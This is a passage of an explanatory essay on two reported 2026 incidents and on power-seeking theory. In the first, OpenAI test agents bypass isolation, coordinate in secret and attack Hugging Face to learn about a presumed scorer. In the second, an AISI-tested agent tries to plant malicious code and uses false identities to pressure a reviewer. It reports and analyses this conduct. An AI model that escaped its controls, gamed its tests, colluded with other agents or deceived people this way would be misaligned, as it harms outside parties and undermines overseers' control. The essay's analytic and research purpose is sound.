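In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet, and had compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI described these actions as misaligned with the goals of the agents' tasks.

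The most detailed account of the agents' reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that studies the capabilities and behaviour of AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into test programs by using a specific weakness. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved came from an internal research model, and most of the rest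 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for answers to their test, but METR concluded that they had already worked out how to produce the answers. According to METR, the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer not obtained in the intended way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the attack would have been unnecessary even for an agent that cared only about its score.

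METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
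| Resetting the target of the task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60 of the 100 agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and roughly 30 acted mainly to find solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had presented a misleading picture. METR's investigators also found that the model sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

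Agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, so misunderstood instructions explain little of this behaviour. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using credentials it had no right to use, but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. METR found that such hesitation very rarely limited what agents did.

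Trained habits may explain more. Many agents joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help, hoping to find something interesting. An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, though METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the behaviour behind the intrusion had emerged more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

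The agents were running with reduced safeguards. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that OpenAI's system-level production guardrails would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. That claim bears on the risk from public products, but not on whether the models themselves tend to act this way.

### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered another case on 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

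Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The actions were not independent, since most came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI has found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

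AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made it look as if the challenge couldn't be solved without going out of scope. As in the tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, an apparently impossible task seems to have encouraged rule-breaking. But AISI says this doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

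AISI concluded that the agents acted to complete the task. It could not yet determine when they understood that they were dealing with the real world, so some may have believed they were in a fictional exercise. No agent tried to break out of the isolated machine it ran on or to attack AISI's own systems.

### Is this power-seeking?

Under the formal definition, breaking in counts as power-seeking if it led to more POWER than an alternative would have, whatever the agent's motive. An agent that controls outside servers as well as its own test environment can bring about more than one confined to the test environment. If the reward functions in the average assign different values to what happens on those servers, breaking in seems to raise POWER, even if the agent only wants to learn about a scorer.

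However, the comparison must also include the chance of getting caught. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access within days, and OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the attack. A calculation that gave enough weight to such outcomes might show that the agents would have had more POWER by staying within their task. The result also depends on the choice of reward functions. If these distinguished only between passing and failing the test, control of the servers would not increase POWER unless it helped an agent pass.

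Seizing control of another company's computers is a way of gaining power in the everyday sense, and so is manipulating someone into approving code. Most of the 100 agents that METR examined were interested in infrastructure or credentials as well as in the scorer. But METR's account contains little evidence that the agents valued this control for its own sake. An agent that had coordinated much of the earlier cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found no connection to the test. When the agents lost their access, some of those still running just told the others that it no longer worked.

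METR's finding about motives is therefore evidence against the agents seeking power as an end, but it fits Omohundro's account of power as a means. The argument for instrumental convergence has always been about agents with unremarkable goals, so the incident isn't reassuring just because the agents were only trying to pass a test. But it is weak evidence that agents with different goals would converge on the same behavior, because almost all of these agents came from one model and had similar tasks.

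Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to end their own runs or make them fail, because the results might help the others. This contradicts the standard prediction that an agent will put its own survival first. However, many of these agents already expected to fail or had little budget left, so they weren't giving up much. One could also treat the whole group as the agent, in which case it was sacrificing some of its members to gain information and access. Turner and colleagues' single-agent definition of power does not determine which description is right.

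### What the tests have not measured

None of these tests gives agents a wide range of final goals and checks whether they seek the same kinds of power. The tests also don't measure how much of its objective an agent would sacrifice for more power, which matters for Tarsney's distinction between a slight preference for power and a willingness to take large risks for it.

*SysAdmin* also gave agents at most 25 turns per task, and Azarm and colleagues suggest that tasks lasting days or weeks might reveal behaviour that short ones do not. The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran for days, but that evaluation wasn't designed to measure power-seeking and doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a method for simulating how models might behave inside AI companies, which is closer to actual deployment but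 is still a simulation.

Researchers also can't rule out that a model recognises a test without saying so. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of test awareness in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but they do not know how often models noticed without mentioning it. The causes in training are also uncertain. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

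No test described here calculates POWER for a deployed model. Researchers could approximate the version of POWER for agents that don't know the best policy by giving a model 100 goals and having it pursue each one twice, once from an ordinary account and once from an administrator's account. If it achieved 60 of the goals from the ordinary account and 80 from the administrator's, the administrator's account would give it 0.2 more power over that set of goals. Researchers would need a separate experiment to establish how often the model moves to the administrator's account when it has the choice, and whether it still does so for goals it could have achieved from the ordinary account.
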